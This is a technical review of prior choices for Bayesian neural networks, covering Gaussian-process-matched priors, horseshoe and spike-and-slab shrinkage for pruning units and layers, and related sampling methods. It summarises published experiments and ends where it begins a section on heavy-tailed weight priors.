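Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, defend Gaussian priors for networks with more units than the task requires. Their simplest example is a linear network with one input and $M$ hidden units,

$$f(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_{1,m}\,w_{2,m}\,x .$$

If fitting the data requires a slope of 1, the $M$ products must add up to 1. As $M$ grows, each weight's posterior variance approaches its prior variance, while the covariance between the two weights of each unit is $1/M$. With 100 units and a prior variance of 1, each pair has a correlation of only about 0.01, but the 100 covariances add up to the required slope. The function can therefore fit the data even though each weight's posterior, viewed alone, looks almost the same as its prior.

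In larger networks, many directions in weight space leave the training predictions unchanged, and a local Gaussian approximation has the prior's variance along them. Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance prior conformity. They also prove a result for ReLU networks of any depth without biases. If layer $\ell$ has $d_\ell$ weights with prior variance $\tau_\ell^2$, the quantity

$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\|W_\ell\|^2}{\tau_\ell^2}-d_\ell$$

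has the same posterior value in every layer. Under the prior it would be zero, so the data change the total squared size of every layer by the same amount, measured in units of its prior variance. If that amount is 20, the average squared weight changes by 0.8 per cent in a layer of 2,500 weights and by 40 per cent in a layer of 50.

To test these ideas, they sampled networks with four hidden layers of 16 units, using up to 10,000 chains and 10 million samples for one data set. Weights in the middle layers closely followed their Gaussian priors. Weights in the first and last layers often had narrow distributions or several peaks, and they relate these shapes to the biases. The weights remained substantially correlated, and they saw no sign of the reversion to the prior that affects wide mean-field approximations.

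They interpret the smooth distributions obtained by pooling many chains as a sign that the posterior is connected. But pooling alone could produce some of that smoothness, because chains that start near different reordered copies of the same network would look smooth when combined even if none left its own copy. Predictive performance largely levelled off after 10 to 20 chains, which suggests that a modest number is enough in practice but does not rule out regions that all the chains missed.

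Sampling under these priors did better than ensembles on the benchmarks. On airfoil noise, ten chains had a log-likelihood of 0.766, compared with 0.029 for an ensemble of 125 networks that took about the same computation. On CIFAR-10, sampling a small residual network with 76,106 weights gave an accuracy of 82.7 per cent, against 82.2 per cent for a deep ensemble of the same size. Sommer and Rügamer cite this work to support keeping the simple Gaussian prior. But the benchmarks compare inference methods rather than priors, so they don't show whether a different prior would predict better.

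## Priors built from Gaussian processes

It is hard to check an independent Gaussian prior on the weights against what we know about a problem. With a Gaussian process, the user can state beliefs about the function itself by choosing a kernel. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

$$\kappa(x,x')=\alpha^2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{l^2}\Big).$$

The amplitude $\alpha$ sets how large the function's values are, and the length scale $l$ sets how quickly they change. With $l=1$, the function's values have a correlation of 0.78 at inputs 0.5 apart and 0.02 at inputs 2 apart. Functions drawn with this kernel are very smooth, while the Matérn family of kernels also allows rougher ones. Several methods search for a prior that makes a network behave like the chosen process.

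### Tuning the weight prior

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, start from a weight prior with adjustable parameters. The simplest version has one variance for the weights and one for the biases in each layer. They compare the network with the target process using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It can be written as

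$$W=\max_{c}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\text{process}}[c(f)]-\mathbb E_{\text{network}}[c(f)]\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the list of a function's values at some chosen inputs, and the maximum is over all functions $c$ whose slope never exceeds 1. A small auxiliary network stands in for $c$. The procedure repeats these steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. For regression, Tran and colleagues used 100, of which 70 came from the training set and 30 were random points in the input range.
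2. Draw 128 functions from the process and 128 from the network's prior, and evaluate them at those inputs.
3. Train $c$ for 200 steps, with new draws each time, to make the difference in the formula as large as possible.
4. Take one gradient step on the prior's parameters to reduce that difference.

They then fix the prior and sample the posterior with SGHMC. The matching never uses the training targets.

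They also tried two more flexible priors. In the hierarchical prior, each layer's variance is itself random. The other prior uses a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations that makes the weights in a layer depend on one another. The number of parameters in the flow grows with the size of the network, so they used it only on fully connected networks.

The target's amplitude and length scale are random too, so each function drawn from the process needs its own matrix factorisation. Factorisation time grows with the cube of the number of chosen inputs but does not depend on the size of the data set. For a network with one hidden layer, Tran and colleagues also tried choosing the four prior variances by cross-validation. Testing 6,561 combinations found slightly better settings but took almost three months of processor time, whereas the matching procedure could run on a laptop.

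### Results by architecture

On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues tested a five-layer convolutional network (LeNet5), a 20-layer residual network and a 16-layer convolutional network (VGG16) with about 3.8 million weights. Only the last two are deep by current standards. The table gives accuracy, with log-likelihood in brackets. "Matched" means tuned to the Gaussian process, and "cold" means sampled at a temperature below 1, chosen on validation data.

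| Method | LeNet5 | 20-layer residual | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.1% (−0.855) | 87.8% (−0.393) | 82.0% (−0.776) |
| Fixed Gaussian | 74.7% (−0.748) | 85.3% (−0.498) | 81.5% (−0.581) |
| Fixed Gaussian, cold | 74.1% (−0.756) | 87.7% (−0.396) | 82.3% (−0.540) |
| Matched Gaussian | 75.2% (−0.736) | 86.9% (−0.429) | 83.3% (−0.518) |
| Fixed hierarchical | 75.2% (−0.721) | 87.3% (−0.409) | 86.0% (−0.435) |
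| Matched hierarchical | 76.5% (−0.695) | 88.2% (−0.381) | 87.0% (−0.413) |

Matching improved both kinds of prior on every network, but in the two deep networks, making the variances random helped more. On VGG16, random variances raised accuracy by 4.6 points before matching, and matching then added 1.0. The results also give some support to the view that a poor prior contributes to the cold posterior effect. On the residual network, the matched hierarchical prior at $T=1$ did better than cooling the posterior under the fixed Gaussian prior, though the matched Gaussian prior did not. On corrupted images, the residual network with the matched hierarchical prior beat the deep ensemble at every level of corruption.

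Regression with different numbers of hidden layers tests the matching more strictly. If the match were perfect, the network would have the same prior over functions at every depth, so exact inference would give the same predictions. The next table gives the root mean squared error on a protein data set of 45,730 cases.

| Hidden layers | Fixed Gaussian | Matched Gaussian | Matched hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
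| 1 | 4.37 | 3.92 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 4.51 | 4.08 | 3.77 |
| 8 | 4.53 | 4.59 | 3.98 |

With eight layers, the matched Gaussian prior no longer had an advantage. Both matched priors had a higher average error with eight layers than with two on all eight data sets, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between data splits. Either the match or the sampling must have worsened with depth.

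Tran and colleagues checked their sampler, SGHMC, against full-data HMC only on networks with two hidden layers. The two methods had similar errors on four of five data sets. On the fifth, a data set on power-plant output, HMC with the matched prior had an error of 3.44 and SGHMC had an error of 3.72.

### Learning the activation function

A network's activation function limits which processes it can imitate. In a wide network with one hidden layer, the kernel is

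$$K(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(a)\,\phi(a')\big],$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are a hidden unit's inputs when the network receives $x$ and $x'$. With $\phi$ fixed, the user can adjust only a few variances. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, therefore learn $\phi$ as well. They represent it by a ratio of polynomials, a piecewise linear function or a tiny network with five hidden units.

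A wide network's outputs are almost Gaussian, so Sendera and colleagues can replace the auxiliary network $c$ with a formula. For two Gaussians with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

For a single output value, this is the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The covariances are estimated from 512 functions drawn from each prior. When the target was a Matérn process, learning the activation function and the weight variances together gave a closer fit than learning the variances alone. Learning only the activation function was generally not enough.

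They conclude that one wide layer can match or outperform the deeper networks of Tran and colleagues in both prior and posterior. Their measurements support this only for the prior. On a one-dimensional regression problem, the Wasserstein distance from the target prior was 7.0 with the learned activation and 7.5 to 8.1 with a tuned three-layer network. The distance from the target's posterior was 10.8 with the learned activation and 5.6 to 6.8 with the tuned network. The closer prior did not give a closer computed posterior, perhaps because the remaining mismatch affected functions that fit the data, or because the sampler had not converged.

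The posterior results were better on a two-dimensional classification problem, where the learned activation was compared with one derived mathematically to reproduce the Matérn kernel. With HMC, the average prediction was closer to the Gaussian process's with the learned activation (an error of 0.03) than with the derived one (0.09), although the Wasserstein distance was slightly larger.

### Mercer priors

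Instead of adjusting a standard weight prior, Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, penalise the network's function directly. Mercer's theorem writes a kernel as a sum of fixed functions $e_n$ with weights $\lambda_n$:

$$k(s,t)=\sum_n\lambda_n\,e_n(s)\,e_n(t).$$

A random function from the process contains each $e_n$ in a random amount with variance $\lambda_n$. The Mercer prior gives the network's weights the density

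$$p(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac12\sum_n\frac{\langle f_w,e_n\rangle^2}{\lambda_n}\Big),$$

where $\langle f_w,e_n\rangle$, the integral of $f_w(t)\,e_n(t)$, measures how much of $e_n$ the network's function contains. A function with a large amount of a component that should be small gets a low density.

SGLD samples this distribution using a random subset of the $e_n$ and estimating each integral from random points. The two factors in the square need separate sets of points, because the square of a single noisy estimate is too large on average.

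Alberts and Bilionis tested the method on Brownian motion, a very jagged random process. The first 20 terms of the sum account for 99 per cent of its variance, but the networks needed about 1,000 terms to reproduce its fine detail. Wider networks approximated the process better, up to about 1,000 units, but adding layers made the approximation worse.

The density also has a mathematical problem, because it restricts the function but not the weights. In the earlier two-weight chain, $w_1$ can grow without limit while $w_2$ shrinks, so any density that depends only on $w_1w_2$ has an infinite integral and is not a probability distribution. With a finite number of terms, sigmoid units have the same problem, because their outputs stay bounded however large their incoming weights become. A finite run can still produce realistic functions, but the weights have no long-run distribution to converge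 to. Adding a Gaussian penalty on the weights would fix this but would also change the prior over functions.

| Method | What the user supplies | Main computation | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weight prior | A process that can be sampled | Training the auxiliary network $c$ before every prior update | VGG16, 16 layers |
| Learned activation | A process that can be sampled | Estimating covariances at every update | One wide hidden layer |
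| Mercer prior | The terms $\lambda_n$ and $e_n$ | Evaluating the network at many extra points in every sampling step | One hidden layer of 2,500 units |

### Gaussian processes over the weights

A Gaussian process can also describe how the weights relate to one another. Karaletsos and Bui (2020), in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*, give every unit $i$ a short random vector $z_i$. A function $g$ drawn from a Gaussian process then produces the weight between units $i$ and $j$:

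$$w_{ij}=g(z_i,z_j)+\text{noise}.$$

Units with similar vectors have similar weights, so the prior correlates weights within and across layers. Two layers of 100 units have 10,000 weights between them but only 200 vectors. Karaletsos and Bui infer the vectors and the function $g$ by variational inference, using 50 inducing points. Using the full covariance is practical only up to a few thousand weights. For larger networks, they treat the weights as independent given the vectors, so the weights are still correlated when the vectors are not fixed.

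In a second version, the weights also depend on the network's input, through another kernel. This lets the user build in a property such as periodicity. Karaletsos and Bui tested both versions on a sine wave, training networks on 100 points and evaluating them between and beyond those points.

| Model | Error between training points | Error beyond training points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights, HMC | 0.12 | 4.34 |
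| Correlated weights | 0.24 | 2.59 |
| Correlated, input-dependent weights, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian process, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Correlating the weights cut the extrapolation error by about 40 per cent but doubled the interpolation error. Making the weights depend on the input as well reduced the extrapolation error to 0.74 with an RBF kernel and to 0.12 with a periodic one. An ordinary Gaussian process with the periodic kernel did about as well. The networks in the main experiments had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units.

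Weights can also follow a random process along the depth of a network. In 2022, Xu and colleagues developed this idea in *Infinitely Deep Bayesian Neural Networks with Stochastic Differential Equations*. If each residual block makes a smaller change as the number of blocks grows, the hidden state in the limit follows

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=F\big(h(t),w(t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the position between the first layer and the last. A suitable prior for $w(t)$ is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, $dw=-w\,dt+\sigma\,dB$, in which $B$ is random noise. This is a Gaussian process whose values at nearby depths are similar. Variational inference replaces the drift $-w$ with a learned function $r(w,t)$ and keeps the noise level $\sigma$. The divergence from the prior is then

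$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\int\|r(w,t)+w\|^2\,dt .$$

The KL divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior stays finite even though the network has infinitely many layers, because both have the same noise level. If their noise levels differed, it would be infinite. A numerical solver sets the number of steps through the network, so the user does not have to fix a number of layers. The accuracy of the approximation still depends on how well the learned drift can match the posterior's drift.

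### Making wide networks easier to sample

A change of variables motivated by the wide-network limit can also speed up sampling. According to *Function-Space MCMC for Bayesian Wide Neural Networks* (2024), Hron and colleagues proved in 2022 that a suitable transformation of the weights makes the posterior approach a standard Gaussian as the network widens.

The transformation uses the fact that, in regression, the last layer's weights $v$ have a Gaussian posterior once the earlier weights $u$ are known. Let $m(u)$ and $\Sigma(u)$ be its mean and covariance, and write

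$$v=m(u)+\Sigma(u)^{1/2}\,\xi .$$

The sampler then works with $u$ and $\xi$, whose joint posterior is

$$p(u,\xi\mid D)\propto\mathcal N(\xi;0,I)\;p(u)\;p(D\mid u).$$

In the two-weight chain, this straightens the curved ridge, because $\xi$ has the same distribution for every value of $w_1$. The remaining difficulty is $p(D\mid u)$, the probability of the data after averaging over the last layer. In the chain, it depends on $w_1^2$, which varies greatly under the prior. With $M$ hidden units, an average of $M$ squared weights replaces $w_1^2$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/M}$, or 0.045 for 1,000 units. The factor $p(D\mid u)$ is then almost constant, so the posterior for $u$ and $\xi$ is close to their Gaussian prior.

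The drawback to this speed is that each gradient needs a matrix factorisation and the whole data set, since $m(u)$ and $\Sigma(u)$ depend on every training example. Deeper networks also need to be wider, because random variation in scale builds up from layer to layer.

### Why not use the Gaussian process itself?

A network's weights affect its predictions only through the function they produce. If the network's prior over functions exactly matched a Gaussian process, its exact posterior would give the same predictions as that process. For regression, the process's predictions can be computed in closed form, so the network would seem unnecessary.

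One reply is that exact Gaussian process inference becomes too slow on large data sets, because its time grows with the cube of the number of cases, whereas a network can learn from small batches. But Gaussian processes also have faster approximations, including those based on inducing points.

The experiments give limited evidence on this point. Tran and colleagues compared their networks with other networks rather than with Gaussian-process regression. Alberts and Bilionis estimate that their method is much faster when each sampled function must be evaluated at many points, but their three applications had only 94, 48 and 51 observations.

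Another reply is that a finite network can learn features and relate its outputs to one another, which the infinite-width limit cannot do. *Simulating Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) lists both restrictions as drawbacks, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also criticises the second. A finite network can avoid them only to the extent that it differs from the Gaussian process. If the two matched exactly, nothing in the hidden layers could change the predictions. Feature learning is therefore a reason to match the Gaussian process only approximately, so that the match sets a sensible scale and smoothness and the architecture supplies the rest.

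Choosing a process is especially hard for images. The RBF kernel compares photographs pixel by pixel, so moving an object slightly can put two pictures of it far apart under the kernel. Tran and colleagues used this kernel for CIFAR-10 with a typical length scale of 512. If the pixel values are standardised, two unrelated images have a squared distance of about 6,100, so the target process gives their outputs a correlation of about 0.98. That is higher than the 0.95 that a plain 20-layer ReLU network gives two orthogonal inputs.

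On handwritten digits, matching LeNet5's prior to a Gaussian process stopped it from assigning nearly every image to one class. But the target Gaussian process had an amplitude of 1, which keeps the outputs small and the class probabilities fairly even, so a network that predicted the same fairly even probabilities for every image would also avoid this failure. Tran and colleagues call their choice of Gaussian processes "essentially heuristic". Their improvements on photographs probably come more from better-scaled weights than from the kernel's assumptions about images.

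## Horseshoe priors that switch off units and layers

The hierarchical prior of Tran and colleagues gives each layer one random variance, which shrinks all the layer's weights in the same proportion. The horseshoe prior also gives each unit its own scale, so it can shrink most units' weights almost to zero and leave those of a few units nearly unchanged.

### Two scales multiplied together

The prior takes both scales from the half-Cauchy distribution $C^+(0,b)$, whose density is $\frac{2}{\pi b(1+a^2/b^2)}$ for $a>0$. Half of its probability lies below $b$, but its tail is so heavy that about 6 per cent of draws exceed $10b$. The weights $w_k$ entering unit $k$ of layer $\ell$ have the prior

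$$w_k\mid\tau_k,v_\ell\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \tau_k^2v_\ell^2 I),\qquad \tau_k\sim C^+(0,b_0),\qquad v_\ell\sim C^+(0,b_g).$$

The layer scale $v_\ell$ pulls every unit towards zero. The unit scale $\tau_k$ can be large enough to let one unit escape.

A single regression coefficient shows the effect. Suppose $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$ have average $\bar y$. For fixed scales, the coefficient's posterior mean is

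$$(1-\kappa)\,\bar y,\qquad \kappa=\frac{1}{1+n\tau^2v^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The shrinkage factor $\kappa$ is near 0 when the prior leaves the estimate alone and near 1 when it removes it. If $nv^2/\sigma^2=1$ and $b_0=1$, then $\kappa=1/(1+\tau^2)$, and changing variables from $\tau$ to $\kappa$ gives

$$p(\kappa)=\frac{2}{\pi(1+\tau^2)}\left|\frac{d\tau}{d\kappa}\right|=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}}.$$

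This is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. Its density rises at both ends like a horseshoe, which gives the prior its name. About 20 per cent of the probability lies below 0.1 and another 20 per cent above 0.9, with only 13 per cent between 0.4 and 0.6.

The table gives the posterior means of two coefficients whose estimates are 5 and 0.5, each with a standard error of 1. The horseshoe means are averaged over $\tau$.

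| Prior | Strongly supported (estimate 5) | Weakly supported (estimate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Horseshoe, $v=1$ | 4.6 | 0.17 |
| Horseshoe, $v=0.1$ | 4.5 | 0.03 |

Reducing the horseshoe's common scale tenfold shrinks the weak coefficient nearly to zero but hardly changes the strong one, whereas a Gaussian prior shrinks both by the same factor.

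This behaviour has theoretical support in linear models. When few coefficients differ from zero, the horseshoe's worst-case squared error grows at the best possible rate, up to a constant (reviewed by Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2019, in *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models*). The result does not carry over directly to networks. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik linearised a network with one hidden layer and found that shrinkage acts on combinations of weights rather than on each weight separately (2026, *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*).

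### Why a unit's weights share one scale

If all the weights into a unit, including its bias, share a scale, a small scale makes them all tiny. A ReLU unit then outputs almost zero for every input, so the user can delete it along with its outgoing weights. Deleting 40 of 50 units in each of two adjacent layers reduces the 2,500 weights between them to 100. A separate scale for every weight would instead scatter near-zero entries across each weight matrix without making the matrix smaller.

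Ghosh and Doshi-Velez used this prior to avoid choosing the number of units in advance. The output layer keeps a Gaussian prior because the task fixes the number of outputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 1,000 units on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. As the network widened, the fit worsened quickly with Gaussian priors but only slightly with the horseshoe. Both versions used mean-field inference, which itself tends to fit poorly in wide networks, so the experiment does not show that the exact posterior under a Gaussian prior would also worsen with width.

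### Inferring weights and scales together

The dependence between weights and scales makes the horseshoe posterior hard to compute. A unit's weights typically lie within about $s$ of zero, where $s=\tau v$ is the unit's combined scale, so the region of high probability narrows like a funnel as $s$ falls. The curvature of the log-prior for each weight is $1/s^2$, so the largest stable HMC step falls from 2 to 0.02 as $s$ falls from 1 to 0.01. An approximation that treats weights and scales as independent cannot represent this dependence and may fail to find sparse solutions.

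Ghosh, Yao and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Structured Variational Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks with Horseshoe Priors*, combine several remedies. They keep the non-centred form of the earlier work, which writes the weights as

$$w_k=\tau_kv_\ell\,\beta_k,\qquad \beta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

$\beta_k$ and the scales are independent under the prior, so the funnel disappears. The posterior still has some dependence because the data constrain only the product of $\beta_k$ and its scale, much as in the earlier two-weight chain.

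They also limit how large the weights of an escaping unit can become. The regularised horseshoe replaces the variance $\tau_k^2v_\ell^2$ with

$$\frac{c^2\,\tau_k^2v_\ell^2}{c^2+\tau_k^2v_\ell^2}.$$

With $c=2$, a combined scale of 0.01 still gives a standard deviation of 0.01, but a combined scale of 100 now gives 2. Units that escape shrinkage therefore have roughly a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $c$, and the method also infers $c$.

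The structured variational family gives each layer a joint Gaussian over the entries of $\beta$ and the logarithms of the unit scales. Its covariance across the inputs and the log-scale is $\Psi+hh^\top$, where $\Psi$ is diagonal and the vector $h$ correlates a unit's weights with one another and with the unit's scale. Between two layers of 500 units, the family needs about 1,500 variance parameters, compared with 250,500 for independent weights. It treats different layers as independent, so it does not capture the dependence between layers that global inducing points do.

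Shrunken weights never become exactly zero, so the user must choose a cut-off for deleting units. Ghosh and colleagues delete a unit if the approximate posterior gives a probability above 0.9 that $\tau_kv_\ell$ is below a threshold, usually 0.001.

### Tests with one and two hidden layers

On the standard regression benchmark, with one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units, the regularised horseshoe predicted better than the original, especially on the smallest data sets. Ghosh and colleagues then used 500 units, far more than these problems need. The structured and mean-field approximations had similar log-likelihoods, but the structured one shrank surplus units more strongly and more consistently across random starts. The structured approximation also predicted about as well as a matrix-Gaussian method without a shrinkage prior, while using much smaller networks.

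They tested two hidden layers in a reinforcement-learning experiment. One network learned to simulate an environment from a few hundred observations, and a second network learned a policy in that simulation. They then tested the policy in the original environment. The two tasks were moving across a two-dimensional map and swinging up a two-link pendulum, known as acrobot.

| Task and hidden layers | Simulation error, standard BNN | Simulation error, horseshoe | Reward, standard BNN | Reward, horseshoe |
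|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, one layer of 500 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 975 | 995 |
| Map, two layers of 100 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 967 | 993 |
| Acrobot, one layer of 500 | 0.924 | 0.558 | −157 | −108 |
| Acrobot, two layers of 100 | 0.710 | 0.656 | −23 | −18 |

The horseshoe prior improved every result and reduced simulation error most in the wider networks. On acrobot, however, changing the architecture raised the reward more than changing the prior did. The one-layer horseshoe network had the lowest simulation error there but a much worse reward than either two-layer network.

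### Pruning to save memory and computation

Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017), in *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, independently used a unit-level horseshoe to compress networks. They point out that removing weights may save little time. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the convolutional layers hold only 4 per cent of the weights but do 91 per cent of the computation. They therefore prune whole units or filters. (A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position in an image.)

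Louizos and colleagues also use the posterior variance to save memory. A weight of $0.5\pm0.1$ does not need to be stored to six decimal places, so they use the average variance in each weight matrix to choose how many bits to store per weight. Mean-field inference can underestimate this variance, in which case the method keeps more bits than necessary.

The compressed network uses only the posterior means of the remaining weights. Each prediction then takes a single pass, but it loses the model uncertainty that averaging over the posterior provides.

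### Sharing a variance budget within each unit

A unit-level horseshoe treats all the inputs to a unit alike. The Dirichlet scale mixture prior of Arnstad and colleagues makes them compete. The weight from input $j$ to unit $k$ has the distribution

$$w_{kj}\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_k^2\,\xi_{kj}),\qquad \sum_j\xi_{kj}=1.$$

Here $\tau$ is the layer's common scale, $\lambda_k$ is the unit's scale, and the shares $\xi_{kj}$ follow a Dirichlet distribution. With a small concentration parameter, a few inputs receive most of the variance. When this parameter is very large, the shares become equal and the prior reduces to an ordinary unit-level prior.

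Arnstad and colleagues compared priors on networks with one hidden layer of 16 units, using the No-U-Turn Sampler for every prior, so the comparison does not depend on a mean-field approximation. On artificial data in which only five of ten inputs mattered, 100 training cases gave a root mean squared error of 2.60 with a Gaussian prior, 2.08 with the regularised horseshoe, and 1.89 with a Dirichlet prior with Student-t unit scales. With 500 cases, the choice of prior mattered much less: the error was 1.15 with the Gaussian prior and 1.11 with each of the other two.

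The Dirichlet priors allowed more weights to be removed. On the abalone data, predictions with half-Cauchy unit scales stayed nearly as accurate until about 90 per cent of the weights were gone. With the Gaussian prior and the regularised horseshoe, errors began to rise at 40 to 50 per cent. With the full training set, all the priors gave similar errors before pruning.

### Recovering a compact convolutional network

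A continuous shrinkage prior often leaves weak units with small but non-zero scales, so the size of the pruned network depends on the threshold. To address this, *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (Mouallem Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen, 2026) splits the ELBO's KL penalty into separate terms for the weights, unit scales and layer scales, and multiplies the unit-scale term by $10^{-9}$. The distribution of each unit's scale then narrows almost to a single best-fitting value, while the weights keep their uncertainty.

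On handwritten digits, the networks started with two hidden layers of between 50 and 1,600 units each. Training left 26 to 36 active units in the first layer and 15 to 32 in the second, with an accuracy of about 97.7 per cent at every starting width. But this is no longer ordinary Bayesian inference. The tiny multiplier also removes most of the prior's direct influence on the unit scales, so the sharp separation is due more to optimisation than to the half-Cauchy distribution.

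*SoU-RHS* (Mouallem Rosa and Arbel, 2026) combined this technique with the regularised horseshoe in networks with six convolutional layers, starting with 128, 256 or 512 filters per layer. The table shows how many filters remained from each starting size, then the accuracy of the networks that started with 512, with log-likelihood in brackets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes.

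| Data set | Filters kept from 768 / 1,536 / 3,072 | Ordinary network | Gaussian BNN | SoU-RHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 115 / 117 / 118 | 95.5% (−0.374) | 92.6% (−0.255) | 95.0% (−0.178) |
| CIFAR-10 | 202 / 205 / 209 | 89.9% (−0.748) | 78.5% (−0.631) | 87.3% (−0.378) |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 / 426 / 430 | 67.1% (−2.543) | 41.8% (−2.161) | 63.1% (−1.318) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 509 / 576 / 594 | 49.6% (−5.527) | 24.3% (−3.344) | 41.0% (−2.472) |

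SoU-RHS produced networks of similar size from very different starting widths. Its predicted probabilities were much better than those of the ordinary network, but it was less accurate, by 8.6 points on Tiny ImageNet. It produced a smaller network than the regularised horseshoe alone, at similar accuracy. On CIFAR-100, starting from 256 filters per layer, it kept 426 filters and reached 62.8 per cent accuracy, while the regularised horseshoe kept 1,323 and reached 62.5 per cent.

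When retrained on the smaller CIFAR-10 architecture, the Gaussian BNN's accuracy rose from 78.5 to 82.2 per cent, while the ordinary network's fell from 89.9 to 80.9 per cent. The surplus filters therefore helped ordinary training but harmed mean-field inference, and removing them may partly explain the gain from pruning over the Gaussian BNN.

The Bayesian models also needed more computation. They trained for 4,000 epochs rather than 500, and each prediction used 100 sampled networks. Training used half the normal KL penalty, which has the same effect as counting every training image twice, so the results are not for the ordinary posterior.

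### Exact zeros without a threshold

A spike-and-slab prior sets each weight to exactly zero (the spike) with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution (the slab). The posterior is hard to explore because $M$ weights have $2^M$ possible patterns of zeros, and gradient-based samplers such as HMC cannot handle the spike.

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* modifies the ZigZag sampler, which moves each weight at a speed of 1, so that a weight reaching zero stops there for a random time with average

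$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi\,p(0)},$$

where $p(0)$ is the slab's density at zero. For $\pi=0.1$ and a standard Gaussian slab, the average stop lasts 22.6 time units. The share of time that a weight spends at zero estimates its posterior probability of being zero.

In networks with three hidden layers of 50 units, trained on Boston house prices, the sticky sampler with $\pi=0.1$ set 89 per cent of the weights to zero. Its error was 2.99, compared with 2.78 for the ordinary ZigZag sampler. With one hidden layer, the errors were 3.07 and 2.88. The standard errors were about 0.2, so neither sparsity nor the extra layers made a clear difference to the error. For the three-layer network, the No-U-Turn Sampler produced about 50 times as many effective draws per gradient as the ordinary ZigZag sampler.

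Exact zeros may also make Bayesian networks less sensitive to noisy inputs. Some pixels are blank in every training image of handwritten digits, so the data do not constrain the weights attached to them. Under a Gaussian prior, those weights keep their full prior variance and add random variation when noise appears in the blank areas. With the sticky sampler, only 5 per cent of those weights were non-zero. In a network with two hidden layers, the sticky sampler handled noise better than the ordinary ZigZag sampler, but not as well as ordinary training. These were single mini-batch runs that had probably not converged.

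### From removing units to removing layers

Pruning units makes a layer narrower but leaves the number of layers unchanged. In a plain network, pruning cannot safely remove a whole layer, because if every unit in that layer outputs zero, no information about the input reaches the next layer.

A smaller network with the same accuracy shows that the original had more units than it needed. To show that a prior makes deeper networks trainable, researchers would have to add layers until training failed with a Gaussian prior, then train successfully with a horseshoe prior at the same depth. The pruning experiments above do not test this. Their deepest networks had six convolutional layers, all of which remained after pruning.

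Residual connections do make it possible to remove layers, because a block with zero weights simply passes on its input. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2018), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, therefore give all the weights in block $\ell$ one random scale $\tau_\ell$:

$$w_{\ell,ij}\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \sigma_0^2\tau_\ell^2).$$

If the posterior for $\tau_\ell$ concentrates near zero, block $\ell$ has almost no effect. A 20-block network with 12 such blocks behaves like a network of eight. Nalisnick and colleagues call the prior automatic depth determination. They also combine it with per-unit scales, so that inference can remove some blocks and narrow the rest.

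The same idea connects shrinkage priors to dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Multiplying a unit's output by random noise is equivalent to giving its outgoing Gaussian weights a shared random scale. Noise that is either 0 or 1 gives a spike-and-slab prior, and half-Cauchy noise gives a horseshoe. Applying one noise value to a whole block corresponds to stochastic depth, which skips blocks at random during training.

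Layer-level shrinkage selects from the blocks already in the network, so inference must still handle the full depth at the start. Small scales make this easier because each block changes the signal only slightly, but heavy-tailed priors can make it harder by producing very large scales. In the earlier recursion for residual networks, a block with $\sigma_w^2=\tau_\ell^2$ multiplies the output variance by $1+\tau_\ell^2/2$. If 20 blocks have independent $C^+(0,1)$ scales, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one scale exceeds 10 and its block multiplies the variance more than 50-fold. Reducing the half-Cauchy's scale from 1 to 0.01 lowers that chance to about 1 per cent.

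## Heavy-tailed weight priors

A horseshoe prior produces large weights through random scales shared by all the weights into a unit. A simpler option keeps the weights independent and replaces each Gaussian with a distribution that gives large values more probability. The usual choices are the Laplace distribution (distinct from the Laplace approximation), the Student-t and the Cauchy.

### How heavy the tails are

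The table compares the four priors for a weight $w$ with scale 1. The Student-t's degrees-of-freedom parameter is set to 3. The distribution is the Cauchy when this parameter is 1 and approaches the Gaussian as the parameter grows.

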